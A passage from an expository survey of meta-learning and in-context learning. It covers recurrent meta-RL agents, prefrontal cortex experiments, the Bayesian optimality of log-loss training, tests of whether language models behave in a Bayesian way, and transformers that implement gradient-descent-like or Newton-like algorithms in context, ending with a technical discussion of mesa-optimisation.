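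In the same paper, about 37% of the units in a network trained on changing bandits tracked how quickly the payout probabilities were changing. Lowering the activity of the two units that tracked this most closely reduced the network's effective learning rate, so these units were helping to control the learning.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed, as a general account, that the state holds a belief about which task the agent currently faces. They compared an ordinary RL² agent with one whose memory they cleared after the first attempt and which received the task's identity as an input from then on. In a bandit where one arm always paid and the other never did, both agents averaged 9.5 out of 10. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched on the first attempt and went straight to the goal on the second.

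This is weak evidence for a belief in the Bayesian sense. Each task had only two versions, and the first attempt revealed which one it was, so the agent never had to weigh uncertain evidence. The experiment shows that knowing the task's identity is enough to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show how the agent's state represents that identity. The belief account does fit some known failures. An RL² agent trained to make a simulated four-legged robot walk forwards could not make it walk backwards, a task it had no reason to hold any belief about.

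Kuo and colleagues tested the idea on tasks with real uncertainty, for which they could calculate the ideal belief exactly. They tried to translate the network's states into ideal beliefs and back, using a method that Mikulik and colleagues had developed for bandits. RL² agents played simple bandits almost perfectly, but the translation from beliefs back to states failed. The agents' states were not the compact summary that an ideal player would keep, and probably included details of the past that no longer mattered.

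The agents that Kuo and colleagues trained to predict had states much closer to the ideal belief and adapted better to a changed task. In one game, the player chooses between two doors, gaining 10 for opening the one with treasure behind it and losing 100 for opening the one with a tiger. The player can first listen for a clue, which loses 1 point, and the tiger sometimes moves. The researchers trained the agents with clues that were 70% accurate, then tested them with clues that were 80% accurate. The RL² agent lost 25.6 on average, while the predictive agent lost 15.9, which was close to optimal.

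In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of recurrent network on mazes and video games, with many attempts at each. Once an agent had adapted to a task and solved it, its state followed a closed loop on every attempt, even though the state was not reset between attempts. After a small disturbance, the state soon returned to the loop, whereas disturbances grew in untrained networks. Similar behaviours corresponded to loops of similar shape.

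Li and colleagues argue that the loops help to explain why recurrent agents are robust. But an agent that starts each attempt in the same place and repeats the same route receives the same sequence of inputs each time, so the state of a stable network will repeat too. The researchers explain how the loops arise in much the same way. The loops are better evidence of how an agent keeps a solution than of how it found one.

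### Does the prefrontal cortex learn this way?

The 2018 paper's main claim is about brains. In the standard theory, the chemical dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, and this signal strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. But activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, also reflects recent choices, rewards and values, as if the region had its own learning system.

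Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine trains a recurrent network made up of the prefrontal cortex and the deeper brain regions connected to it. Dopamine acts as the outer loop, slowly adjusting the network's connections. The network's activity is the inner loop, which learns each new task quickly without changing those connections.

This would explain a puzzling result in monkeys. The reward alternated between two targets. When a monkey found that the reward for one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other target also changed, before it had any new experience of that target. A network trained on the same task behaved similarly, because its reward predictions already reflected the rule linking the two targets. In all, the paper reproduced six groups of findings this way. The simulations were meant to match the findings qualitatively, not precisely, so they show that the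 theory could be right but don't test it strongly.

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test on mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. They trained mice to choose between two water spouts whose chances of reward changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over several weeks, the mice got better at following the changes. The researchers used a light-activated protein to block the strengthening of connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. Mice that received this treatment throughout training improved more slowly. The treatment had no detectable effect on mice that were already experts, which still adjusted to each change. Silencing the region's activity in expert mice, however, largely stopped them from using past rewards.

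These results fit the proposal that slow learning across sessions depends on changes in connections, while fast learning within a session depends on activity. However, the groups were small, with five mice in each of the two plasticity experiments, and the protein doesn't block every kind of change in connections. The experiments also didn't interfere with dopamine, so they don't show whether dopamine trains the network.

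In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded from a different part of the prefrontal cortex while four rats learned a new rule. The rats collected food from three areas. The chance of finding food in an area fell while a rat stayed there and recovered after it left. At first, a reward made the rats more likely to stay. Later, they often left straight after a reward and came back once the chance of food had recovered.

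The brain activity changed in parallel. The researchers used the recordings to estimate how strongly a rat was inclined to leave. Late in training, this estimate dropped sharply as the rat entered a new area, before it had found out whether there was food, and the effect grew with learning in three of the four rats. Rewards also no longer lowered the estimate. Sun and colleagues regard this as support for the 2018 proposal, but they did not examine the connections between neurons. It is still unknown how the prefrontal regions share the work with each other and with the rest of the brain.

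## Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian inference

The recurrent agents came close to ideal play on simple bandits but fell short of it on longer ones. Ortega and colleagues proved that minimising log loss leads to Bayesian forecasts, which is why a trained network should come close to the ideal. Their proof depends on a few conditions, which help to explain when real networks depart from it.

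### Why the lowest loss is Bayesian

In the earlier family of coins with biases of 0.9 and 0.1, half of all training sequences begin with heads. Of these, 90% come from the 0.9 coin and 10% from the 0.1 coin, so the second toss is also heads in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A network that is given one head, but not told which coin produced it, gets the lowest loss by forecasting 0.82. Bayes' rule gives the same number. The training sequences that begin with heads already contain the two coins in the right proportions, so the network can produce this forecast by matching the frequencies in its data, without being given the rule.

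The general proof works the same way. Let $P(\theta)$ be the probability that training draws task $\theta$, and $P(x\mid\theta)$ the probability that this task produces the sequence $x$. A forecaster gives the whole sequence a probability $\pi(x)$, the product of its forecasts at each step, so its total log loss is $-\log \pi(x)$. Its average loss over all tasks and sequences is

$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\log\pi(x) = -\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x)$$

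where $P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(x\mid\theta)$ is how often $x$ occurs in training overall. The task has dropped out of the formula because the forecaster never sees it. A forecaster that used $P$ itself would have an average loss of $-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$. The difference between the two is

$$\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)} \ge 0$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when $\pi$ and $P$ agree, so $P$ is the single best forecaster. To get its forecast for the next item, we divide the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one:

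$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \frac{P(x_{\le t})}{P(x_{<t})} = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ means everything before step $t$. The right-hand side is the posterior predictive, the average of the forecasts suited to each task, weighted by how probable each task is given $x_{<t}$.

This forecaster's total loss exceeds that of a forecaster that knows the true task $\theta^*$ by at most $-\log P(\theta^*)$, however long the sequence. With two equally likely coins, this limit is 0.69, the loss from a single fifty-fifty forecast.

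A trained network can match exact Bayesian inference only if some setting of its weights produces the right forecasts, training finds that setting, and the task comes from the training distribution. The first condition rules out networks without memory, since the posterior depends on earlier items. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) proves that no amount of extra capacity makes up for a lack of memory. The third condition failed when the two-coin learner was given a coin of bias 0.6.

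### Fourteen tasks with known answers

Mikulik and colleagues tested whether trained networks reach the exact Bayesian solution on fourteen tasks where it can be calculated. In ten of them, an LSTM had to predict the next observation. Three of these prediction tasks used families of coins, three used families of three-sided dice, two used numbers scattered around an unknown average, and two used numbers from an exponential distribution. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose rewards and two with rewards that varied continuously. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks for each task.

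They first compared behaviour. In the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the exact solution the same observations and summed the KL divergence between their forecasts over all steps of the episode. In the bandit tasks, they compared rewards instead, because several choices can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact solutions in both kinds of task. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training but alike by the end.

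Two systems can give the same answers by different methods, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the systems' internal states. For a coin, the exact solution's state is two counts, while the LSTM's state was 64 numbers. They used a test from theoretical computer science, under which one machine simulates another if each state of the second can be matched to a state of the first, so that matched states give the same output and lead to matched states after every input.

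The researchers reduced the LSTM's state to the number of dimensions the exact solution needs, between two and four, and trained a small network to translate between this reduced state and the exact solution's state. On new episodes, they measured how close the translated state was to the real one and whether the other system, when placed in the translated state, gave the same output as the original.

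Translating states from the LSTM to the exact solution worked well on both measures, but translating in the other direction often produced the wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the LSTM keeps more detail than it needs. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the exact solution with the same counts, but they may leave the LSTM in two different states, and no translation can turn one state into two. The method may also have contributed, because when the researchers put a translated state into the LSTM, they set all its other dimensions to their averages, a combination that may never have occurred in training.

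Results from untrained networks make the comparison harder to interpret. In the bandits especially, the translated states were often about as accurate for an LSTM with random weights as for a trained one. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network sends nearly every history of inputs to a different state. The network records the history without doing anything useful with it, and the translator can then compute the counts itself. A few dimensions captured most of the variation in the networks' states both after training (88–97%) and before it (93–98%), so that result isn't informative either.

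A successful translation of states shows that the information is present in the network, but we need the outputs to tell whether the network uses it. The trained LSTMs pass that test when we only observe them. Placing the LSTM in a state derived from the exact solution, which was the closest step to an intervention, often failed.

A newer method uses only the network's outputs, not its internal state. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a transformer on tosses of coins with evenly spread biases, then showed it 32 tosses, including 5 heads. They had it continue the sequence many times, feeding its own tosses back in, and recorded the share of heads in each completed sequence. These shares were distributed much like the exact posterior over the coin's bias. When the transformer was shown no tosses, the shares were spread almost evenly from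 0 to 1, like the biases of the training coins.

The continuations reveal more than a forecast for the next toss does. A forecast of 0.5 could mean that the coin is almost certainly fair, or that it is equally likely to have a 0.9 or 0.1 chance of landing heads. In the second case, most continuations would have about 90% or about 10% heads, which distinguishes it from the first. Aswadi and colleagues also used the method to follow transformers as they shifted from one Bayesian predictor to another during training.

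### Coins that change without warning

In all these tasks, the network's memory was cleared whenever the task changed. Real data rarely come with a signal that something has changed. For example, a document can change topic in the middle of a page. Genewein and colleagues therefore trained networks on sequences of 256 coin tosses in which a new coin could replace the old one at any point, without any signal.

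Suppose a sequence begins with 20 heads, followed by 3 tails. The biases in this experiment were more often near 0 or 1 than in the middle, and for a single coin the best forecast of the probability of heads is the number of heads plus a half, divided by the number of tosses plus one. If the same coin produced all 23 tosses, the forecast is 20.5/24, or 0.85. If a new coin arrived after the 20th toss, only the three tails count, and the forecast is 0.5/4, or 0.13. The three tails have a probability of about 0.0002 with the old coin and 0.31 with a new one. Even if a switch at that point had only a 1% chance beforehand, a switch is now about 18 times as likely as no switch, and the combined forecast is 0.16.

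This example considers one possible switching point. The exact solution has to weigh every possible set of switching points, and there are $2^{255}$ such sets for 256 tosses. Efficient exact methods exist only for certain switching rules, and the researchers used two of these rules as their standard. In one, a switch occurs at the halfway point with probability ½, each half may then switch at its own halfway point with the same probability, and so on.

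They trained ungated recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added memory stack, and transformers, ten times each. In their best runs, all came close to the exact solution for the halfway rule, though the ungated network was slightly behind. For the other rule, every run of every network matched the exact solution almost perfectly. When the coin changed at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as a forecaster that was told about each switch.

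The networks had also learned the assumptions built into their training data. Those trained on the halfway rule did worse on segments of random length than on data that followed the rule, as did the exact method for that rule. The networks' performance fell slightly less than the exact method's, and the networks that had matched that method most closely in training tended to lose more. An imperfect copy of the Bayesian solution can therefore help on unfamiliar data. Similarly, transformers trained on a limited set of linear functions can do better on new functions than the exact solution for their training set. All the networks got worse on sequences longer than those in training, but the LSTMs declined least when the researchers extended the sequences to 4,096 tosses.

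### From synthetic tables to real ones

The proof doesn't require the training tasks to be real. A developer can write a program that generates tasks, train a network on them, and then use the network on real data. TabPFN, a transformer for data in tables, is trained this way, on synthetic tables in which it has to predict missing answers from rows that include the answer. To use it on a real table, say of patients and their diagnoses, a user enters the rows with known diagnoses as context and adds a new patient. The transformer then predicts the new patient's diagnosis in a single pass, with its weights unchanged. Aswadi and colleagues describe TabPFN as the state of the art on small real-world tables, both for sorting rows into classes and for predicting numbers.

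The program that generates the tables acts as the prior. Writing this program can be much easier than doing the Bayesian calculation, because the developer only has to produce examples from the prior, without computing a posterior. The transformer learns once, during training, to approximate the posterior predictive distribution for all the tables it will later receive.

Real tables don't come from that program, so the proof gives no guarantee for them. A forecaster's accuracy on a real table depends largely on how often the program produces relationships like those in the table. If the program never produces a certain kind of relationship, an ideal forecaster trained on its tables would not learn that kind of relationship from any number of rows.

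Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a network's average squared error into two parts. The first is the gap between the network and the ideal Bayesian forecaster, and their upper bound on this gap falls as the number of training tasks grows. The second is the ideal forecaster's own error, which no amount of training can remove because a few examples leave the task uncertain.

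If training mixes several types of task, the ideal forecaster's uncertainty about the type falls exponentially as examples arrive. If a program generates many kinds of table for training, the forecaster should therefore need only a few extra rows to identify the kind, and the variety should make it more likely that one of them resembles the real data.

When the inputs differ from those in training, the theory adds a penalty only to the gap between the network and the ideal. This penalty is proportional to the distance between the two input distributions, which is roughly how far we would have to move the data points to turn one into the other. But the theorem applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. It also covers only changes in the inputs, so it doesn't apply to a real table whose columns are related to the answer in a way that never occurred in the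 synthetic tables.

### Are language models Bayesian?

Nobody knows the distribution of tasks behind the text that language models learn from, so there is no exact Bayesian solution to compare them with. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked instead for properties that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information.

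The first property is exchangeability, which means that reordering the data doesn't change its probability. A Bayesian learner for the evenly spread family of coins gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails-heads-heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Conversely, according to a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, any forecaster that treats an unlimited sequence as exchangeable is equivalent to a Bayesian learner with some prior. Researchers can therefore use exchangeability to test for Bayesian behavior without knowing the prior.

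The second is the martingale property, which follows from the first. It requires that a forecaster's own invented data should not change its forecast on average. After three heads and a tail, the same learner forecasts heads with probability 2/3. Let it invent the next toss from this forecast. It will invent heads two-thirds of the time, which raises the forecast to 5/7, and tails one-third of the time, which lowers it to 4/7. The average is

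$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{5}{7}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{4}{7}=\frac{2}{3}$$

so nothing has changed. Now imagine a forecaster that reacts too strongly to the latest toss, moving to 0.9 after heads and 0.4 after tails. Its average becomes 0.73. It has become more confident of heads without receiving any new evidence.

Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the model lacks the martingale property, the results it generates can shift the drug's estimated benefit, and the estimate may depend on which patient the model fills in first.

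They tested six models, including Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT. In the coin test, each model received 50 tosses and continued the sequence many times. When the continuations were 25 tosses long, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, although GPT-4 often didn't. With 100 tosses, the models failed more often. They did worse on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a test that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

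Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as they saw more data. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but closer to the Bayesian rate in Mistral and the largest GPT-3. These two models also did best in the coin experiments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained further to follow instructions, which may have moved them away from pure prediction. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

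The failures on long continuations are the weaker part of the evidence because, as the paper points out, a small chance of error at each step adds up. A model with a 1% chance of error at each toss will make at least one error in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations.

The tests also assume that a Bayesian learner would treat the tosses as exchangeable, but a learner whose prior includes changing coins would not. The exact solution for coins that switch without warning gives a different forecast after 20 heads followed by 3 tails than after the same tosses in mixed order, and its forecasts for distant tosses drift towards 0.5 because the coin may change before then. It would fail both tests while following Bayes' rule. Order nearly always matters in ordinary text, so it makes sense for a model trained on text to predict patterns in a list of tosses. The failures show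 that the models don't treat such data as independent draws from a fixed source, but don't rule out Bayesian inference over a wider range of possibilities. This makes no difference to the drug company, because the order of its patients is irrelevant.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models fail these tests but measure how much extra log loss the failures cause compared with a Bayesian forecaster. When the order of the examples is irrelevant, the average extra loss equals the extra loss that would remain if we averaged the model's forecasts over all orders, plus the loss added by using just one order.

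In the coin test, the language model Qwen2.5 received 256 tosses. Its extra loss on the next toss was 0.020 bits for the version with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion, compared with the one bit of information in a fair coin toss. The researchers calculated these losses after mixing 1% of an even distribution into the models' forecasts, rather than using the raw forecasts, which limits the penalty for confident mistakes. After 256 tosses, almost any sensible method gives nearly the same forecast, including one that simply repeats the observed share of heads.

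Short sequences are more informative. After four tosses, the smaller model's forecasts, averaged over different toss orders, were 0.011 bits from the Bayesian forecast and about 0.145 bits from the observed share. The model behaved as if it had a prior that kept it from drawing extreme conclusions from so few tosses.

The order of the worked examples made little difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to test language models. Averaging the smaller model's predictions over 16 orders of the same examples raised its accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

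The sensitivity to order seems to come from the way transformers represent position. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses, some with information about position and some without. Reordering the tosses had no measurable effect on the forecasts of those without it. In Qwen2.5, restarting the position numbers at each example cut the variation in forecasts between orders to about a twentieth, though it made them slightly less accurate.

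Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary questions. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. The average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently.

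A steady average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. It also doesn't show that the answers are right, since a model that always repeated the same wrong answer would be perfectly steady. Kim and colleagues' result still suggests that some of the incoherence is temporary, and they reduced it further with more training without lowering accuracy.

### What a prompt can change

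If a network is close to Bayesian, a prompt acts as evidence. It can raise or lower the probability of tasks already in the network's prior, but it can't add new ones. Genewein and colleagues (2025) use this to determine when a prompt alone can adapt an ideal Bayesian forecaster. A long enough prompt always can if the target is a single task with nonzero probability under the prior.

Prompt length matters because a prompt has to make the forecaster confident as well as correct. Suppose the prior is uniform over all biases and the target is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. After a prompt of one head and five tails, the forecast is 2/8 = 0.25, which is already close. But if the next five flips all land heads, the forecast jumps to 7/13 = 0.54. After a prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails, the same five heads move it only from 0.21 to 0.24.

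No prompt can make a learner predict a pattern that its prior excludes. A learner trained on independent tosses will still forecast 0.5 after heads-tails-heads-tails-heads-tails, however long the alternation continues. Prompting can also fail to produce mixtures of tasks, such as the equal mix of 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Producing these predictions requires changing the weights.

The same view applies to steering a network by changing its internal activity directly. In the family with biases of 0.9 and 0.1, a prompt of two heads multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 coin by 81. A change to the network's activity that had the same effect on the odds would alter its later forecasts in the same way, without any tosses. Chlon and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5, using two prompts with different counts and copying a small part of the network's activity from the first to the second.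 This moved the second prompt's forecast 85–88% of the way towards the first's, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The result is evidence that the network uses the information it stores, which a successful translation of states does not show.

But direct changes can also have effects that no evidence could. The adjustable vectors that Genewein and colleagues used as prefixes pushed the networks into states that real tosses don't produce. Six such vectors were more effective than the best possible prompt of six tosses. They even made a transformer with random weights forecast coin tosses almost as well as the exact solution, although its forecasts deteriorated quickly beyond the 50 tosses for which the researchers had tuned the vectors. They had little effect on an untrained LSTM. So when tuned vectors bring out an ability in a transformer, that ability may not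 have come from its original training.

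## Transformers that learn linear functions from examples in the prompt

The LSTM of 2001 learned new functions from examples that arrived one at a time. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, gave transformers the same kind of problem, with all the examples available in the prompt. Their main experiment used linear functions of 20 inputs. Such a function multiplies each input by its own coefficient and adds up the results:

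$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{20}x_{20}$$

The coefficients belong to the hidden function and are separate from the network's weights. For every prompt, the researchers drew new coefficients and inputs from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The prompt listed examples, each a set of inputs followed by its answer, and ended with a query, a set of inputs whose answer the transformer had to predict. The transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. It trained for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, or 32 million functions in all.

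Least squares, the standard method for this problem, picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. If several sets of coefficients fit perfectly, it picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Twenty examples give 20 equations for the 20 unknown coefficients, so least squares makes no errors from then on. With fewer than 20 examples, too few to determine the function, the transformer did about as well as least squares. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 has an error of 1.

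Memorising the training functions can't explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million would have given an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on only 10,000 functions, the best match would have given an error of about 0.5, but the transformer was nearly as accurate as before.

They also trained transformers on other families of functions, including small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which were all that mattered for these trees. The transformer had an advantage because it had already trained on millions of trees of the same kind.

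### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

These results showed that a transformer could learn linear functions, but not how. Late in 2022, two groups proposed that it learns them by running gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, on a small model held in its activations. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent.

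Take a function with one input and two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The hidden coefficient is 2, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent starts from a guess, say $w = 0$, and lowers the loss, here half the summed squared error:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2\right]$$

At $w = 0$ the slope of this loss is $(0-2)\times 1 + (0-4)\times 2 = -10$. With a step size of 0.1, the coefficient moves to 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the prediction for the query is 1 × 3 = 3.

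Now let an attention head use each example's input as its key, the answer as its value, and the new input as the query. The products of query and keys are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. Linear attention, a simplified kind that leaves out the softmax, multiplies each value by its product and adds up the results. With the same scaling of 0.1, this gives 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, the same prediction. The two calculations agree because they only group the terms differently:

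$$\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\,x_{\text{query}} = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\, x_{\text{query}})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Gradient descent works out the new coefficient first and then applies it to the query. The attention head gets the same result without ever working out the coefficient.

A second layer can take a second step if the first layer also updates the examples. After the first step, the coefficient is 1, which predicts 1 for the first example and 2 for the second. These predictions are too low by 1 and 2. The second layer computes the same sum with these remainders, 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, and adds it to the earlier prediction to get 4.5. The second step of ordinary gradient descent gives a coefficient of 1.5 and the same prediction. Here every step halves the remaining error, so the predictions approach 6, the least-squares answer.

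With softmax, the head in this example would instead turn the products 3 and 6 into shares of about 5% and 95% and output 3.9, close to the more similar example's answer of 4. A weighted average of 2 and 4 cannot reach 6, although later parts of the network could rescale it.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a different construction that uses ordinary transformer layers. It shows that single layers can copy, multiply, divide and add, and uses these operations to build both a gradient step on one example and a version of least squares.

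Both constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that language models learn from text in this way. Titles such as "Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" can make these three claims sound like one, but the evidence for each is very different.

### What a single layer learns

There is strong evidence that one layer of linear attention learns to perform gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on linear functions of ten inputs, with ten examples of each function. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple correction for scale, its weights were also almost identical to weights built by hand to perform that step. A layer that used the average of the trained and hand-built weights worked just as well. These comparisons of weights are better evidence than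 matching predictions alone, because they concern the calculation inside the layer.

The trained layer also failed where gradient descent fails. If we triple every input in the example, the pairs become (3, 6) and (6, 12), the query becomes 9 and the right answer becomes 18. The same step size now gives a coefficient of 0.1 × (3 × 6 + 6 × 12) = 9 and a prediction of 81. In the experiments, the errors of the layer and gradient descent rose together when the inputs covered a wider range than in training.

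Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that when inputs follow a bell curve, the weights that give a single linear layer its lowest average loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a different step size for each direction in which the inputs vary. According to Ahn and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that training by gradient descent reaches these weights. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) has a similar proof for a different distribution of data.

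If the inputs vary equally in all $d$ directions and the prompt contains $n$ examples, the best step size for the average loss is

$$\eta = \frac{n}{n+d+1}$$

With fewer examples the step is smaller, which keeps the layer from relying too much on scarce data. The average error at this step size is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$, scaled so that always answering 0 gives an error of 1. With $d = 20$ inputs and $n = 40$ examples, that is 21/61, or 0.34. The 12-layer transformer reached 0.0006 on the same problem, so a single gradient step can't explain its accuracy.

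### Deeper networks use faster methods

Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with two and five linear layers had lower errors than two and five steps of plain gradient descent. A variant of gradient descent they called GD++ matched the networks closely. Before each step, it shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. This helps because a step size that is safe for those directions is too small for the others. For the five-layer network, however, the evidence came only from its behaviour, because averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones no longer worked. The proofs are also weaker for deep networks. Ahn and colleagues mostly identify weights at which the slope of the training loss is zero, without showing that no other weights give a lower loss.

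Akyürek and colleagues compared transformers of different depths with ordinary softmax attention. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, but not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large coefficients. Networks with eight or more layers matched least squares.

When the answers contained random noise, large transformers matched ridge regression with exactly the preference for small coefficients that Bayes' rule requires. For one input, the Bayesian estimate is

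$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ the variance of the coefficients in training. In the earlier example, if both variances are 1, the estimate is 10/(5 + 1) = 1.67, and the prediction is 5 instead of 6. This fits the general result that minimising the training loss leads to Bayesian predictions. The Bayesian account specifies which answer is best, while the gradient-descent account is about how a network calculates it, so both can be true.

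Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that deep transformers use a faster kind of method. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature, which determines how far to move. In the example, the curvature is $S = 1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, and the least-squares coefficient is 10/5. Iterative Newton, a second-order method, finds 1/5 without dividing, by improving an estimate $M$ of it:

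$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

Starting from $M = 0.1$, the estimates are 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. Multiplying each estimate by 10 gives a coefficient, and multiplying the coefficient by 3 gives a prediction.

| Prediction | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2nd | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 3rd | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4th | 5.63 | 5.98 |
| 5th | 5.81 | 6.00 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the error, measured as a fraction of the right answer, whereas each step of Newton's method squares it. Gradient descent would need 16 steps to match the fifth Newton prediction.

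Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on the 20-input problem and added a separately trained output to each layer, to see what the network could predict at that depth. Between the third and ninth layers, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each successive layer grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The difference was clearest when half the directions of the input had 100 times the variance of the other half. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge on this data, while Newton's method converged within 21. A transformer trained on such data still closely matched Newton's method.

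This rules out plain gradient descent as an explanation of the deep transformer, but it doesn't identify the method the transformer uses. Fu and colleagues found a similar match with BFGS, another second-order method, and claim only that the transformer approximates some method of this type. They also proved that a transformer can carry out Newton's method with one iteration per layer, which is too slow to account for three iterations per layer. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no answer.

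The disagreement is partly about names, because a variant of gradient descent can match the speed of Newton's method by estimating the curvature indirectly. Vladymyrov and colleagues showed this in 2024, as Fu and colleagues note. Later work replaced the idea that each layer takes one plain gradient step, but kept the broader idea that each layer improves an estimate.

Reusing the same layer changes the best method again. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) studied a linear transformer that applies one layer twice to functions of two inputs. With fewer than 15 examples, the best weights only rescale the gradient along each input. With 15 or more, they also rotate it, so the step no longer points straight downhill.

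Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM on the same problem. Its errors were much larger than the transformer's, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. They suspect its limited memory is the cause.

### Mesa-optimisation

Most of these experiments used data arranged as pairs of inputs and answers. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, came closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. Each item $s_t$ was a list of numbers that depended on the previous item through a hidden rule, and the rule changed from one sequence to the next. The data had no marked examples, but every pair of neighbouring items could serve as one, with the earlier item as the input and the later one as the answer.

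The researchers proposed that the transformer fits a linear model $\Phi$ to the sequence so far by using the slope of this loss:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\right\|^2$$

They called this process a mesa-optimiser, a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for an optimisation process that a network acquires through training, rather than one its designers built in. The base optimiser is the outer loop of training. The mesa-optimiser here changes only $\Phi$, which exists in the network's activity and differs for each sequence.

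This theory requires each position to hold both an item and the one before it, but the transformer receives them separately. After training, a linear decoder could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. The 2022 paper found something similar in a two-layer network that received inputs and answers at separate positions. That network's accuracy matched one gradient step, not two, probably because it needed its first layer to combine each input with its answer.

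Decoding doesn't show that later layers use this information for gradient descent. As further support, the 2023 paper introduced a new kind of layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly. This idea is closely related to recurrent memories updated by a gradient step at each position.

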